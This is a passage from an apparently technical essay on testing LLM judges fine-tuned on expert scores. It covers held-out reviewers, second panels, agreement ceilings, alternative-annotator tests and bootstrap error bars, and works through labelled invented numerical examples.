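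Results from speech research also suggest that it is hard to guess which split will matter. *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (Cooper, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that unseen speech systems were especially difficult for models that predict speech quality ratings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reported on a competition whose main test included both unseen systems and unseen listeners. None of the 21 teams made significantly larger errors on unseen systems, while 16 did on clips rated by unseen listeners. In a second track, based on a different listening test, unseen systems were harder for four teams and unseen listeners for none. Each group of listeners in the main test had rated its own set of clips, so the effect of unseen listeners is probably mixed with the effect of unseen clips.

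A claim about future performance requires a test set split by date. If the training data include reviews written after a treatment guideline changed, a judge can apply the new guideline to older test answers and appear to have predicted the change.

Splitting by reviewer puts all of a person's scores in the same part of the data. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes such a split, in which the same post may still appear in several parts. Orlikowski and colleagues used the same arrangement. Their fine-tuned models predicted new people's ratings better than a prompted model did, even when given only the text, so some of what the models learned carried over. But they could have memorized how other people rated the same text. The prompted model was also a different version of Llama 3 from the fine-tuned one, so this was not a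 strict comparison with a base judge.

Testing on a different field removes cues specific to one kind of material, but general shortcuts can still work. Yang and colleagues trained one model on questions about television clips and another on questions about films, without showing either model the video. On the television questions, the film-trained model got 31% right, compared with 49% for the television-trained model and 20% for guessing. On the film questions, the film-trained model got 37% right and the television-trained model 33%. These results suggest that a fair part of the biases transfer, unless the models were partly relying on common sense, though Yang and colleagues conclude that the biases don't transfer.

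Holding out cases and reviewers together is the strictest of the seven tests, but it uses up a lot of data. Suppose every reviewer scores every case, and the developer holds out a fifth of each. Training can then use 64% of the scores, and the test uses only 4%. The other 32% involve a new case or a new reviewer, but not both. It is cheaper to plan for this test from the start by asking extra reviewers to score only the test cases.

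### A second panel

The most direct test of imitation uses two panels. The old panel scores the training items and a separate set of test items on new cases. The new panel, whose scores play no part in training, scores the same test items with the same rubric and without seeing the old panel's scores. The developer then measures the agreement of the base judge and the tuned judge with each panel. Write A_old and A_new for agreement with the two panels. The transferred share is

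T = [A_new(tuned) − A_new(base)] / [A_old(tuned) − A_old(base)].

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Base judge | 60% | 60% |
| Tuned judge | 78% | 69% |
| Gain | 18 points | 9 points |

Half the gain transferred (9 of 18 points). The other half seems to have come from learning what this particular panel liked. Memorizing cases can't explain this difference, because both panels scored the same new cases. Without the base judge's score for comparison, the fall from 78% to 69% would look like a modest loss.

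The choice of new panel determines what counts as imitation. If both panels trained at the same hospital, they may share a local habit, and the calculation will count that habit as transferred skill. That is acceptable if the hospital wants a judge that applies its own standard, but a developer who wants to sell the judge to other hospitals needs a new panel that trained elsewhere.

The new panel may also be stricter, which lowers exact agreement even if the judge ranks the answers correctly. Huang and colleagues saw a similar result in the second track of the speech competition, where predictors ranked the systems well but often missed the exact scores. A developer can also calculate T with a rank correlation, or use some of the new panel's scores to correct the scale of both judges before comparing them on the rest.

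It is best to report both gains along with the ratio, because when the gain with the old panel is only two points, a small error in either gain can move T from 0 to 1. T can also be negative if training made the judge worse by the new panel's standard, or greater than 1 if the new panel's scores are less noisy than the old panel's.

### When the new panel is noisier

Noise in the new panel's scores makes T too low. Suppose the verdicts are pass or fail, and each reviewer departs from the panel's settled view on a random fraction e of the items. If a judge agrees with the settled view on a share A* of items, its measured agreement is

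A = A*(1 − e) + (1 − A*)e = e + (1 − 2e)A*.

If reviewers err on a fraction e of items, their errors multiply the judge's measured gain by 1 − 2e. If the new panel errs on one item in ten and the old panel makes no errors, a judge that transferred everything it learned will appear to have transferred only 80% of it.

Agreement within each panel gives an estimate of e. Two reviewers on the same panel agree when neither departs from the settled view or both do, which happens with probability P = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives

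1 − 2e = √(2P − 1).

Suppose members of the old panel agree with one another on 82% of items and members of the new panel on 68%, which gives factors of 0.8 and 0.6. In the invented example, the corrected gains are then 18/0.8 = 22.5 points on the old panel and 9/0.6 = 15 points on the new one, so T rises from one half to two thirds.

Agreement between the panels provides a check on this correction. If the panels held the same settled views and differed only in noise, a reviewer from one would agree with a reviewer from the other on

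(1 + 0.8 × 0.6) / 2 = 74%

of items. If they actually agree on about 74%, the two panels probably have the same standards, and a corrected T of two thirds is more likely to reflect chance or a faulty assumption than imitation. If they agree on only 65%, the panels really do see the items differently, and the judge may well have learned the old panel's view.

The correction assumes that slips are independent and equally likely in both directions. Reviewers who discuss items before scoring them will agree more often than their individual reliability warrants, so the correction will underestimate the noise. It also treats differences of taste within a panel as noise. A developer with the budget can avoid some of these problems by having several people on the new panel score each item.

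Two groups of labellers sometimes agree with each other as often as members of the same group do. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on training models to write summaries, hired labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). These figures show no sign of separate standards. But the researchers judged labellers' accuracy against their own choices, so the two groups were probably less independent than physicians at two hospitals would be.

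Another option is to repeat the experiment in reverse, training a second judge on the new panel and testing it on both. Noise in the new panel then affects the denominator of T instead of the numerator. If all the skill transfers and the factors are 0.8 and 0.6, T is 0.75 in one direction and 1.33 in the other. Multiplying the two values cancels the noise and gives 1. A real difference in standards would tend to push the product below 1. Both panels must score training items, which roughly doubles the cost. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) describes a broader version called cross-study validation, which trains on one study at a time and tests on all the others.

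### Leaving out one reviewer at a time

Many developers can't afford a second panel, but they can leave out one reviewer at a time from the first. With ten reviewers, they train a judge on the scores of nine, test it on new cases scored by the tenth, and repeat this until each reviewer has been left out once. For comparison, they also train judges on data that includes the tenth reviewer's scores on other cases, keeping the total amount of training data the same. The transferred share is the average gain when the reviewer is left out of training divided by the average gain when the reviewer is included.

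Testing on a left-out reviewer works only if that reviewer has no influence on the training scores. If the target for an item is the average of three scores, the developer must recalculate it without that person's score. If the reviewers discussed the item and settled on one number, nobody can remove one person's influence afterwards, which is a good reason to record scores before any discussion.

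The tenth reviewer's cases may simply be harder. Moving a few of that reviewer's items into training, as Geva and colleagues did, helps show whether the judge does worse because the cases are hard or because the reviewer is unfamiliar. Having several reviewers score the same cases is even better.

Leaving out one reviewer also can't reveal a habit that all ten share, because the judge will learn it from the other nine. The method measures how much the judge copies individual reviewers, so a second panel is still needed to measure how much it copies habits the whole group shares.

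Ten reviewers provide only about ten observations on whether a judge works for new reviewers, however many items they score. Suppose the judge's true gain varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of τ, and results on single items vary with a standard deviation of σ. With R reviewers who each score m items, the variance of the average gain is roughly

τ²/R + σ²/(Rm).

Adding items shrinks only the second term. If τ were 8 points and σ were 50 points (invented values), ten reviewers scoring 100 items each would give a standard error of 3.0 points. Ten times as many items would lower it only to 2.6, but spreading the original 1,000 scores across 40 reviewers, with 25 items each, would lower it to 2.0. For this purpose, it is better to recruit more physicians and have each one score fewer items.

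The same arithmetic applies wherever data come in groups. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), on identifying drones by their radio signals, notes that the bias and variance of the estimate depend on the number of independent recordings, not the number of segments cut from them. Baygin and colleagues note that 10,000 images from three clinics amount to three experiments on whether a model works at a new clinic. Ten reviewers may amount to slightly fewer than ten independent experiments, since the ten judges share most of their training data.

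At this scale, an average can hide large differences between people. In Baygin and colleagues' constructed example, accuracy averages 71.0% but ranges from 50% to 95% across people. A developer with ten reviewers can easily publish all ten results. If reviewers scored different numbers of items, the developer should also decide whether to weight reviewers or items equally, because a reviewer who scored many items can otherwise dominate the average.

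### How often do researchers hold out reviewers?

Published studies of trained judges very rarely hold out reviewers. The clearest example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, though its labellers were hired workers, not specialists in a profession. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy.

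Whether a loss of 2.8 points is small depends on the model's accuracy before this training, which determines the transferred share, T. If the model was guessing between two answers, with an accuracy of 50%, the gains were 22.4 and 19.6 points and T is 88%. If it started at 60%, T is 77%, and at 65%, T is 62%. In all three cases, most of the gain would have transferred. It is unclear how far this applies to expert reviews. All the labellers worked for the same company, so they may have shared habits that this test could not detect.

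Deng and colleagues held out annotators on eight datasets, though for a somewhat different purpose. For annotators not seen in training, their vectors describing individual annotators clearly improved on the text alone in only one dataset.

For judges trained on the reviews of physicians, mathematicians or translators, there appears to be no published test that changes only the reviewers, although an unsystematic search could easily miss one. The biomedical translation study used new linguists but also switched to a different field. Rouillard and colleagues had new panels of physicians rescore some diagnoses, but their judges were not fine-tuned. Buckley and colleagues held out none of PrecepTron's 11 physicians. If their public dataset of 7,395 physician scores identifies who gave each score, other researchers could hold out one physician at a time. However, some physicians may have scored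 only one or two of the tasks, so holding one out might also remove many of a task's scores.

### Controls that need no new reviewers

Some checks need only the existing scores. In the simplest, the developer shuffles the training scores across items, trains a judge in the usual way and tests it on the real test scores. Its kappa or rank correlation should be about zero. If the judge still does well, information is leaking from the test set.

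In another constructed example, Baygin and colleagues show how much such a leak can inflate accuracy. The 60 cases have random labels, so there is nothing to learn. Cross-validation gives 93.3% accuracy if a researcher first uses all 60 cases to pick the measurements that best predict the labels, but 51.7% if the researcher picks them using only the training cases in each round.

Shuffling the training scores within each reviewer's set of items can reveal whether a judge imitates the reviewers. It preserves each reviewer's leniency but breaks the link between an item's quality and its score. If a judge trained on these scores still predicts the real ones, it has probably learned to infer the reviewer from an item's subject. If the reviewers didn't score comparable work, differences in quality between their items could produce the same result. Shuffling all the scores together can't reveal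 imitation, because it also erases the differences in leniency between reviewers.

### Judges that see only part of the item

Another check is to train a simple model on only an item's length or style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* for public benchmarks of paired answers, using letter patterns, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words. Their model picked the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs on RM-Bench, 62.4% on RewardBench and 67.4% on MT-Bench, where people had voted for the better answer.

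To prevent a bias toward length, RewardBench uses preferred answers that are no longer than the others. This seems to overcorrect, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench was the hardest to exploit, probably because it includes every answer in three styles and compares them in all combinations.

A high score for a style-only model sets a more demanding baseline for the judge. If length alone predicts physicians' scores with a correlation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.55 from a tuned judge is little evidence of medical skill. The high score doesn't prove that the labels are bad, since better answers may really be longer. The style-only model should receive the items in the same form as the judge, one at a time or in pairs, because a model that receives only one answer can't apply a rule such as "choose the shorter of the two."

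A related control shows the judge the answer without the question. A physician who sees only a list of diagnoses can't say whether it fits the patient, so a judge shouldn't be able to either. Yang and colleagues found that their model got 46.6% of the television questions right from the answer options alone, and the question added only 2.3 points. The translation metric that saw neither the source nor the reference came similarly close to COMET. A judge can legitimately agree with reviewers to some extent without seeing the case, because an answer can contradict itself or recommend something dangerous for anyone. But if a tuned judge keeps most of its gain over the base judge under this control, it can't have learned much about matching answers to patients.

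### Changing the quality and keeping the style

The controls so far look for shortcuts. It is also possible to test directly whether a judge notices what it should. The developer makes small edits to an item, some of which change its quality while others change only its wording, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues treat this as a test of construct validity, which means whether an instrument measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on item x and Tx for the edited item. They use two measures:

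S = Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)] for edits that should make no difference,

R = Pr[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)] for edits that should.

Both S and R are necessary, because a judge that gives everything the same verdict has a perfect S but an R of zero, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect R but an S of zero.

Chen and colleagues studied whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited sentences, for example by changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance" or extending a finding from one group to everyone, and another checked the edits. Three people then compared the original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Seven prompted judges from other model families scored the sentences. Since S and R depend on how large a change in score counts as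 a new verdict, the researchers set this threshold for each judge so that S was at least 0.90.

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges were steady but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of them. On average, the judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "most", 45% of the time and the removal of a hedge 21% of the time. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

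Good edits were hard to make. To lengthen sentences harmlessly, the first model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In a first batch of 46 sentences, most readers thought that the meaning had changed in 67% of them. A filter for such phrases lowered this to 11%, but the readers still disagreed so often about the lengthened sentences that the researchers left them out. The omission matters because a preference for longer text is one of the habits that developers most want to detect. In medicine, physicians would have to confirm that each edit has its intended effect.

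Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their judges, but their test could compare a judge before and after training. If the judge learned real skill from physicians, R should rise without a fall in S. For instance, it should mark an answer down when someone changes a safe dose to a dangerous one, and ignore a change from paragraphs to bullet points. Edits can also test for a suspected habit. If the old panel seems to like guideline citations, the developer can add an unnecessary one to each of 100 answers and see whether the tuned judge raises its scores more than the base judge does. This needs no second panel, but the developer has to think of the habit first.

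### Choosing settings without spoiling the test

Developers usually train many versions of a judge, with different prompts, learning rates or numbers of passes over the data. If they pick the best version using the test set and report its score there, that score will be too high. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of two points. The best will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Versions tested on the same items tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as some reported gains.

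The usual remedy is to choose settings on separate validation data and use the test set once. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation does this repeatedly, with an outer loop that sets aside some groups for testing and an inner loop that divides the remaining groups to choose the settings. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) used a statistical correction instead. It selected the best of 1,000 configurations by cross-validation, then applied a bootstrap method, which resamples the data, to correct for the optimistic performance estimate that such selection produces. The speech competition limited the problem by letting teams submit predictions 30 times a day for the development set but only three times in all for the test set.

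PrecepTron's developers compared four versions, trained with one or three passes over the data, with and without resampling. They do not describe using separate validation cases to choose between them. The effect is probably small, because there were so few versions and the one they released did not have the highest accuracy on most tasks.

The validation data should be grouped the same way as the test data. Suppose a developer reserves a new panel for the final test but chooses the number of training passes using items that the old panel scored. The final result will be unbiased, since the new panel had no part in the choice, but the chosen version may be the one that copies the old panel most closely. Fewer passes might have worked better for the new panel. Similarly, among the soft prompts for judging toxicity, the version that scored better on the shop's data did worse on the new dataset.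 With 12 reviewers, a developer could train on eight, choose settings on two and test on the last two, then rotate the groups so that each reviewer is in the test group once.

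## How high can a judge score when the experts disagree?

A held-out score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score a judge could get. Physicians' scores contain noise and personal habits, so even a judge that perfectly reproduced what qualified physicians agree on would not match their scores every time. The best agreement such a judge could reach is the ceiling, which a developer can estimate from how well the reviewers agree with one another.

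### Deriving the ceiling

Write a reviewer's score as

yᵢⱼ = sᵢ + dᵢⱼ,

where sᵢ is the shared signal for item i and dᵢⱼ is everything else in reviewer j's score, such as taste and noise. Assume that dᵢⱼ is unrelated to the signal and to the same term for other reviewers. Two reviewers' scores then have only the signal in common, and their correlation is

r = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_d²).

This is a single reviewer's reliability, the share of the variance that comes from the signal. A perfect judge outputs sᵢ itself, so its correlation with the reviewer is

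σ_s² / [σ_s · √(σ_s² + σ_d²)] = √r.

An imperfect judge does worse. If its scores correlate at c with the signal and are uncorrelated with dᵢⱼ, they correlate at c√r with the reviewer's scores.

Taking the mean of k reviewers divides σ_d² by k, which raises the reliability to

r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

and the ceiling to √r_k. Suppose r = 0.5. Two reviewers correlate at 0.50 with each other, while the perfect judge correlates at √0.5 = 0.71 with either of them. For the mean of three reviewers, r₃ = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the perfect judge reaches 0.87.

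Percent agreement has a similar ceiling. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the fact that nobody can observe how often annotators are right, but anyone can observe how often two of them agree. If two reviewers agree on a share P of pass-or-fail verdicts, the earlier correction for a noisy panel implies that a perfect judge agrees with one of them on

[1 + √(2P − 1)] / 2

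of the items. The dietitians who compared chatbot answers agreed with one another 75% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 85%. GPT-4, at 64%, was therefore 21 points behind a perfect judge.

The ceiling and the judge's score must use the same measure because two measures can move in opposite directions, as accuracy and kappa did for PrecepTron on the emergency-room task.

The derivation also treats reviewers as equally reliable, so one careless member of a panel makes the ceiling too low for the others. Discussion before scoring inflates r. The value of r also depends on the items. Physicians' scores might correlate at 0.8 on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers but at only 0.4 on answers that are all fairly good, so r should be estimated from the test items.

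The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers' habits are independent. If a whole panel shares a habit, the formula counts it as signal. For the two NeurIPS committees, the predicted correlation of 0.75 implies that a judge's correlation with one committee's average scores can reach at most 0.87, while the observed 0.55 lowers that ceiling to 0.74. A judge that correlated at 0.80 with one committee would be suspicious only under the lower ceiling.

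### What it means to beat the reviewers' agreement

Many researchers have treated inter-rater agreement as the ceiling on a model's performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this idea with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items as positive or negative, with some randomness. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on the pooled labels reached an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves.

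The square-root rule gives a maximum kappa of √0.16 = 0.40. The best possible yes-or-no judge in this simulation would reach only about 0.35, because the rule assumes the same error rate on every item, while the annotators are nearly certain about some items and nearly guessing on others. The trained model was therefore about as good as it could be.

In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, made them more consistent, or hid from the model a feature that the annotators used. The model still scored above the annotators' agreement in many of these settings, though not when too much of the annotators' information was hidden from it. They also cite 20 real systems that scored above agreement. Mistaking agreement for a ceiling on a model's score can be expensive. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected new word-similarity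 ratings partly because models had reached inter-annotator agreement on the old ones.

However, a judge can beat the reviewers' agreement, r, without being superhuman. One reviewer's scores correlate at √r with the shared signal. If a judge has learned no habits and its scores correlate at a with a reviewer's, they correlate at a/√r with the signal. So when a exceeds r, the judge tracks the signal better than a typical reviewer does. The average of a few reviewers' scores does too. The table shows this for r = 0.5.

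| Judge's correlation with one reviewer | As close to the shared signal as |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | one reviewer |
| 0.58 | the mean of two reviewers |
| 0.61 | the mean of three reviewers |
| 0.67 | the mean of ten reviewers |
| 0.71 | a perfect judge |

A judge that scores 0.55 does better than a single reviewer but worse than two reviewers combined. Its advantage over a single reviewer may just be that its scores are less noisy, since they aren't affected by fatigue.

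A judge's correlation with the panel's mean has to be compared with that of a reviewer outside the panel. With r = 0.5, a fourth reviewer no better than the other three would correlate at 0.61 with their mean, but at only 0.50 with each of them. Comparing the judge's correlation with the mean to the correlation between two reviewers therefore gives the judge an advantage of 0.11. Comparing it to each panel member's correlation with the mean puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the mean includes that member's own score, which raises the correlation to 0.82.

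### Scores above the ceiling

A judge can predict reviewers' stable habits on new items, but not the noise in their scores. Suppose that the shared signal accounts for half the variance of each reviewer's scores, stable habits for 30% and noise for 20%, and that the same three reviewers score every item. A judge that predicts only the signal can reach a correlation of at most 0.87 with their mean score, while one that also predicts their combined habits can reach 0.95. If a judge trained on this panel reaches 0.92 on new cases, it has probably learned some of those habits, unless the test set leaked or the ceiling estimate is wrong.

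Having each reviewer score the same items twice would show how much of the disagreement between reviewers is stable. In this example, a reviewer's two sets of scores would correlate at 0.80, while scores from two different reviewers would correlate at 0.50. In the study of Twitter sentiment, annotators agreed with themselves more than with one another on all but one dataset. *Consistency is Key* (2023) finds that researchers in natural language processing very rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

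A model that classifies brain recordings may have scored above its ceiling. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, trained it to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and it was right on 99.0% of the 276 test recordings in a standard dataset. Earlier researchers had conjectured a ceiling of about 90%, based on how often experts agree in routine practice. If experts agree 90% of the time, the formula gives a ceiling of 95%, still well below the model's score.

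A single team labelled that dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that a model can learn to replicate one rater or team. The recordings may also have been unusually clear, because the dataset's creators chose them to suit machine learning. Accuracy fell to 86.7% on a larger and more varied collection from the same hospital, with labels extracted automatically from clinical reports. Either explanation could account for the drop, and automatic labelling also adds errors.

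### The alternative annotator test

A more practical question for a developer may be whether the judge could replace one reviewer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. The test requires labels from at least three people on the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose three physicians, A, B and C, have each passed or failed the same 100 answers. The test sets A aside and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or A agrees better with B and C. Suppose the judge agrees better on 10 answers, A agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. The test counts a tie for both sides, so the judge is at least as good as A on 85% of answers, and A is at least as good as the judge on 90%. For numerical scores, the test instead compares how far the judge's and A's scores are from those of B and C.

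The judge is five points behind, but it is much cheaper, so the test allows it a margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the annotators are experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the judge's true shortfall is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because it checks whether the judge is not much worse, rather than whether it is better. The observed shortfall has a standard error of five points, so it is three standard errors below a margin of 20, and the judge counts as beating A. It would be only one standard error below a margin of 10, which is not enough.

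The test repeats this for B and C, and corrects for making several comparisons at once. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The result depends heavily on the margin. With a margin below 5 points, every model failed on almost every dataset, and with one above 30 points, nearly every model passed. Their rule sets the widest margin for experts because experts are expensive, but mistakes in expert tasks may also have serious consequences. They accept that such consequences are a good reason to choose another margin, and a narrower one seems wise for medical decisions.

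Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so the researchers want the agreement among annotators reported alongside the result. A judge can do well just by matching the most common score. For example, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency, and the small Mistral model passed the test for consistency because it gave mostly top marks too.

### Replacing one label at a time

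Many datasets don't fit this test, because each reviewer scored only some of the items or nobody recorded who gave which score. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that requires only that each item have at least three human labels.

1. Draw items at random from the dataset until there are as many as it contains, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels.
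3. Make a copy of these labels and replace one label per item, chosen at random, with the judge's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels (R_h) and for the mixed labels (R_m).
5. Compute R_m − R_h + 0.1(1 − R_h), where the last term is the margin.

The researchers repeated this 300 times for each judge. A judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. The margin lets the judge increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

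They set the margin with simulations in which they knew the right answers. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the better judges.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of input, so there were 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 pairs (35.3%) passed, and 95 (47.3%) passed when each model used its best prompt. Pairs that passed with 300 items typically needed at least about 110 to pass.

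The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. On the loneliness task, replacing one human label in three with a model's lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61 at best. Few of the 20 tasks require professional training, so 35% is not an estimate for medicine or mathematics. The researchers prompted the models and did not fine-tune any on the datasets' labels.

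One dataset of small photographs had known answers, which allowed a direct check. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little if the human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a judge that labeled at random began to pass when the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

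### How a judge can pass by learning its panel

Both tests measure the judge against the panel's own labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test always predicts the panel's majority verdict or mean score, which is what fine-tuning on that panel teaches. The calculation doesn't account for whether the majority is right or whether other qualified reviewers would agree with it.

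As an example with invented numbers, suppose half the variance in a physician's scores comes from the signal that all qualified physicians share, 20% from a habit shared by physicians at the same hospital, and 30% from personal taste and noise. The old panel works at one hospital and the new panel at another, which has an unrelated habit. The table gives correlations with one member of each panel.

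| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Another member of the same panel | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Judge that knows only the shared signal | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Judge that has also learned the old panel's habit | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The judge that learned the local habit easily outperforms a human colleague on the old panel's labels and would probably pass either test, but it does worse than a human colleague on the new panel's labels. Its score also stays within the ceiling computed from the old panel's agreement, √0.70 = 0.84, so that check would not reveal the problem either.

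The simulations by Omar and colleagues show the same weakness. When they split the annotators into two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did unless the groups were nearly equal in size. In another simulation, the annotators tended to make the same mistakes as each other. Judges more accurate than the annotators always passed if they shared this tendency, but only 91% passed if they didn't. The researchers state that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with its annotators.

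They suggest running the test separately within each group when different groups' views matter. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

Running the test on labels from a new panel, as in the two-panel design, solves this problem for a fine-tuned judge. A pass then shows that the judge can replace a reviewer whose labels were not in its training data.

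### Judges that agree with people more than people do

In 49 of the 71 pairs that passed, replacing a human label with the model's raised the panel's agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 54 prompted judges. Three trained annotators and the judges scored each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and four judges that the researchers call super-consistent had average kappas with the annotators of 0.804 to 0.813.

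Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may pick out the right score more reliably than any one person does, or may follow the majority and ignore subtleties that cause reasonable people to disagree. They say they can't tell which is true from the benchmark, and propose further experiments with unambiguous answers and with domain experts.

If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, a perfect judge would reach about √0.80 = 0.89, and the mean of two annotators about 0.84. The best judge, at 0.813, is only slightly better than one annotator, and less noise could easily explain the difference. Each judge scored each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and its results were averaged, while each person scored the pair only once. Averaging makes the judge's scores more consistent without improving its underlying judgment. However, a judge that oversimplifies would look the same,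 because siding with the majority also raises agreement.

The label "super-consistent" is shaky in any case. It applies to judges with

z = (κ_judge − μ) / σ > 1,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. Three annotators form only three pairs, so σ is a very rough estimate. The published z-scores are also erratic. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o have almost the same kappa (0.730 and 0.728), but their z-scores are −2.73 and −1.55, apparently because the human average changes with the judge in the group.

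For most grading, a steadier judge is an advantage. But a researcher who wants to preserve the variety of human opinion can use a stricter version of the test by Omar and colleagues, which also fails judges that raise agreement too much. With the usual margin, the stricter version passed 3% of simulated judges that were more accurate than people, compared with 98% for the ordinary test.

### Error bars for cases and reviewers

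All these comparisons need confidence intervals, which *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends as standard practice for agreement measures. Researchers often compute them with a bootstrap, which draws items from the dataset with replacement, recalculates the measure and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used 5,000 bootstrap samples to check annotators' labels in five languages. In one case, all three annotators agreed on 84% of items, but kappa was 0.25 and its interval included zero.

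Drawing items estimates how much the result might change with new items from the same reviewers, but not how much it might change with different reviewers. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), thirteen people rated how various practices affect software quality, and the standard deviation of kappa across all possible pairs of raters was between 0.04 and 0.05. The researchers considered this small enough to rely on a single pair, but it is about four times the 0.012 lead that made the best judge in *Judge's Verdict* look better than people.

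A bootstrap can account for variation in both cases and reviewers. Each round draws cases and reviewers separately, with replacement, keeping all the answers to a case together. It then recalculates the tuned judge's gain over the base judge using only the scores that the drawn reviewers gave to the drawn cases.

Suppose four physicians each pass or fail the same 100 answers, one per case. Compared with the base judge, the tuned judge's agreement with each physician changes by +13, +10, +2 and −1 points, an average gain of 6. The two judges differ on about a quarter of the answers. The table shows how the uncertainty depends on what the calculation treats as independent. The standard error is larger when cases are treated as independent than when verdicts are, because physicians tend to agree about the same answer. The value for cases is assumed.

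| Treated as independent | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 verdicts | 2.5 points | 1 to 11 points |
| Cases | 3.6 points | −1 to 13 points |
| Reviewers | 3.3 points | −0.5 to 12.5 points |
| Cases and reviewers | 4.5 points | −3 to 15 points |

The last standard error combines the two above it. Those two both include the roughly 2 points of noise left in single verdicts, so the calculation subtracts it once: √(3.6² + 3.3² − 2.0²) ≈ 4.5. The gain looks convincing if all 400 verdicts count as separate evidence, but not once the calculation allows for new cases and new physicians.

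Even the widest interval is too narrow, because four reviewers are too few to show how much reviewers vary. With three reviewers, a bootstrap can draw only ten different combinations. The AltRA-Test has the same limitation when a few people label everything, because it draws new items but still uses only those people's labels.

The ceiling is uncertain too. If r is estimated at 0.5 but could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the ceiling against one reviewer could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.77, so a judge that scores 0.74 might be above or below it. The best way to check is to recalculate both the judge's score and the ceiling in each bootstrap round and look at the difference. When a round draws the same reviewer twice, the calculation should leave out the agreement between the two copies, which is perfect by construction and would raise the ceiling.

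## Does agreeing with experts make a judge right?

A judge's fidelity is how closely its verdicts match those of experts, and its correctness is how often they are true. Comparing the judge with a second panel of physicians can show whether it has learned what physicians in general believe, but those beliefs can be wrong.

For verdicts with two options, such as pass or fail, the relation is simple. Let g be the share of items on which the judge is right and the expert is wrong, and let l be the share on which the expert is right and the judge is wrong. Then

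agreement = 1 − (g + l),

judge's accuracy = expert's accuracy + g − l.

Agreement depends on the sum of g and l, while accuracy depends on their difference. In an invented example, the experts are right 80% of the time.

| | g | l | Agreement with experts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base judge | 15% | 10% | 75% | 85% |
| Tuned judge | 3% | 4% | 93% | 79% |

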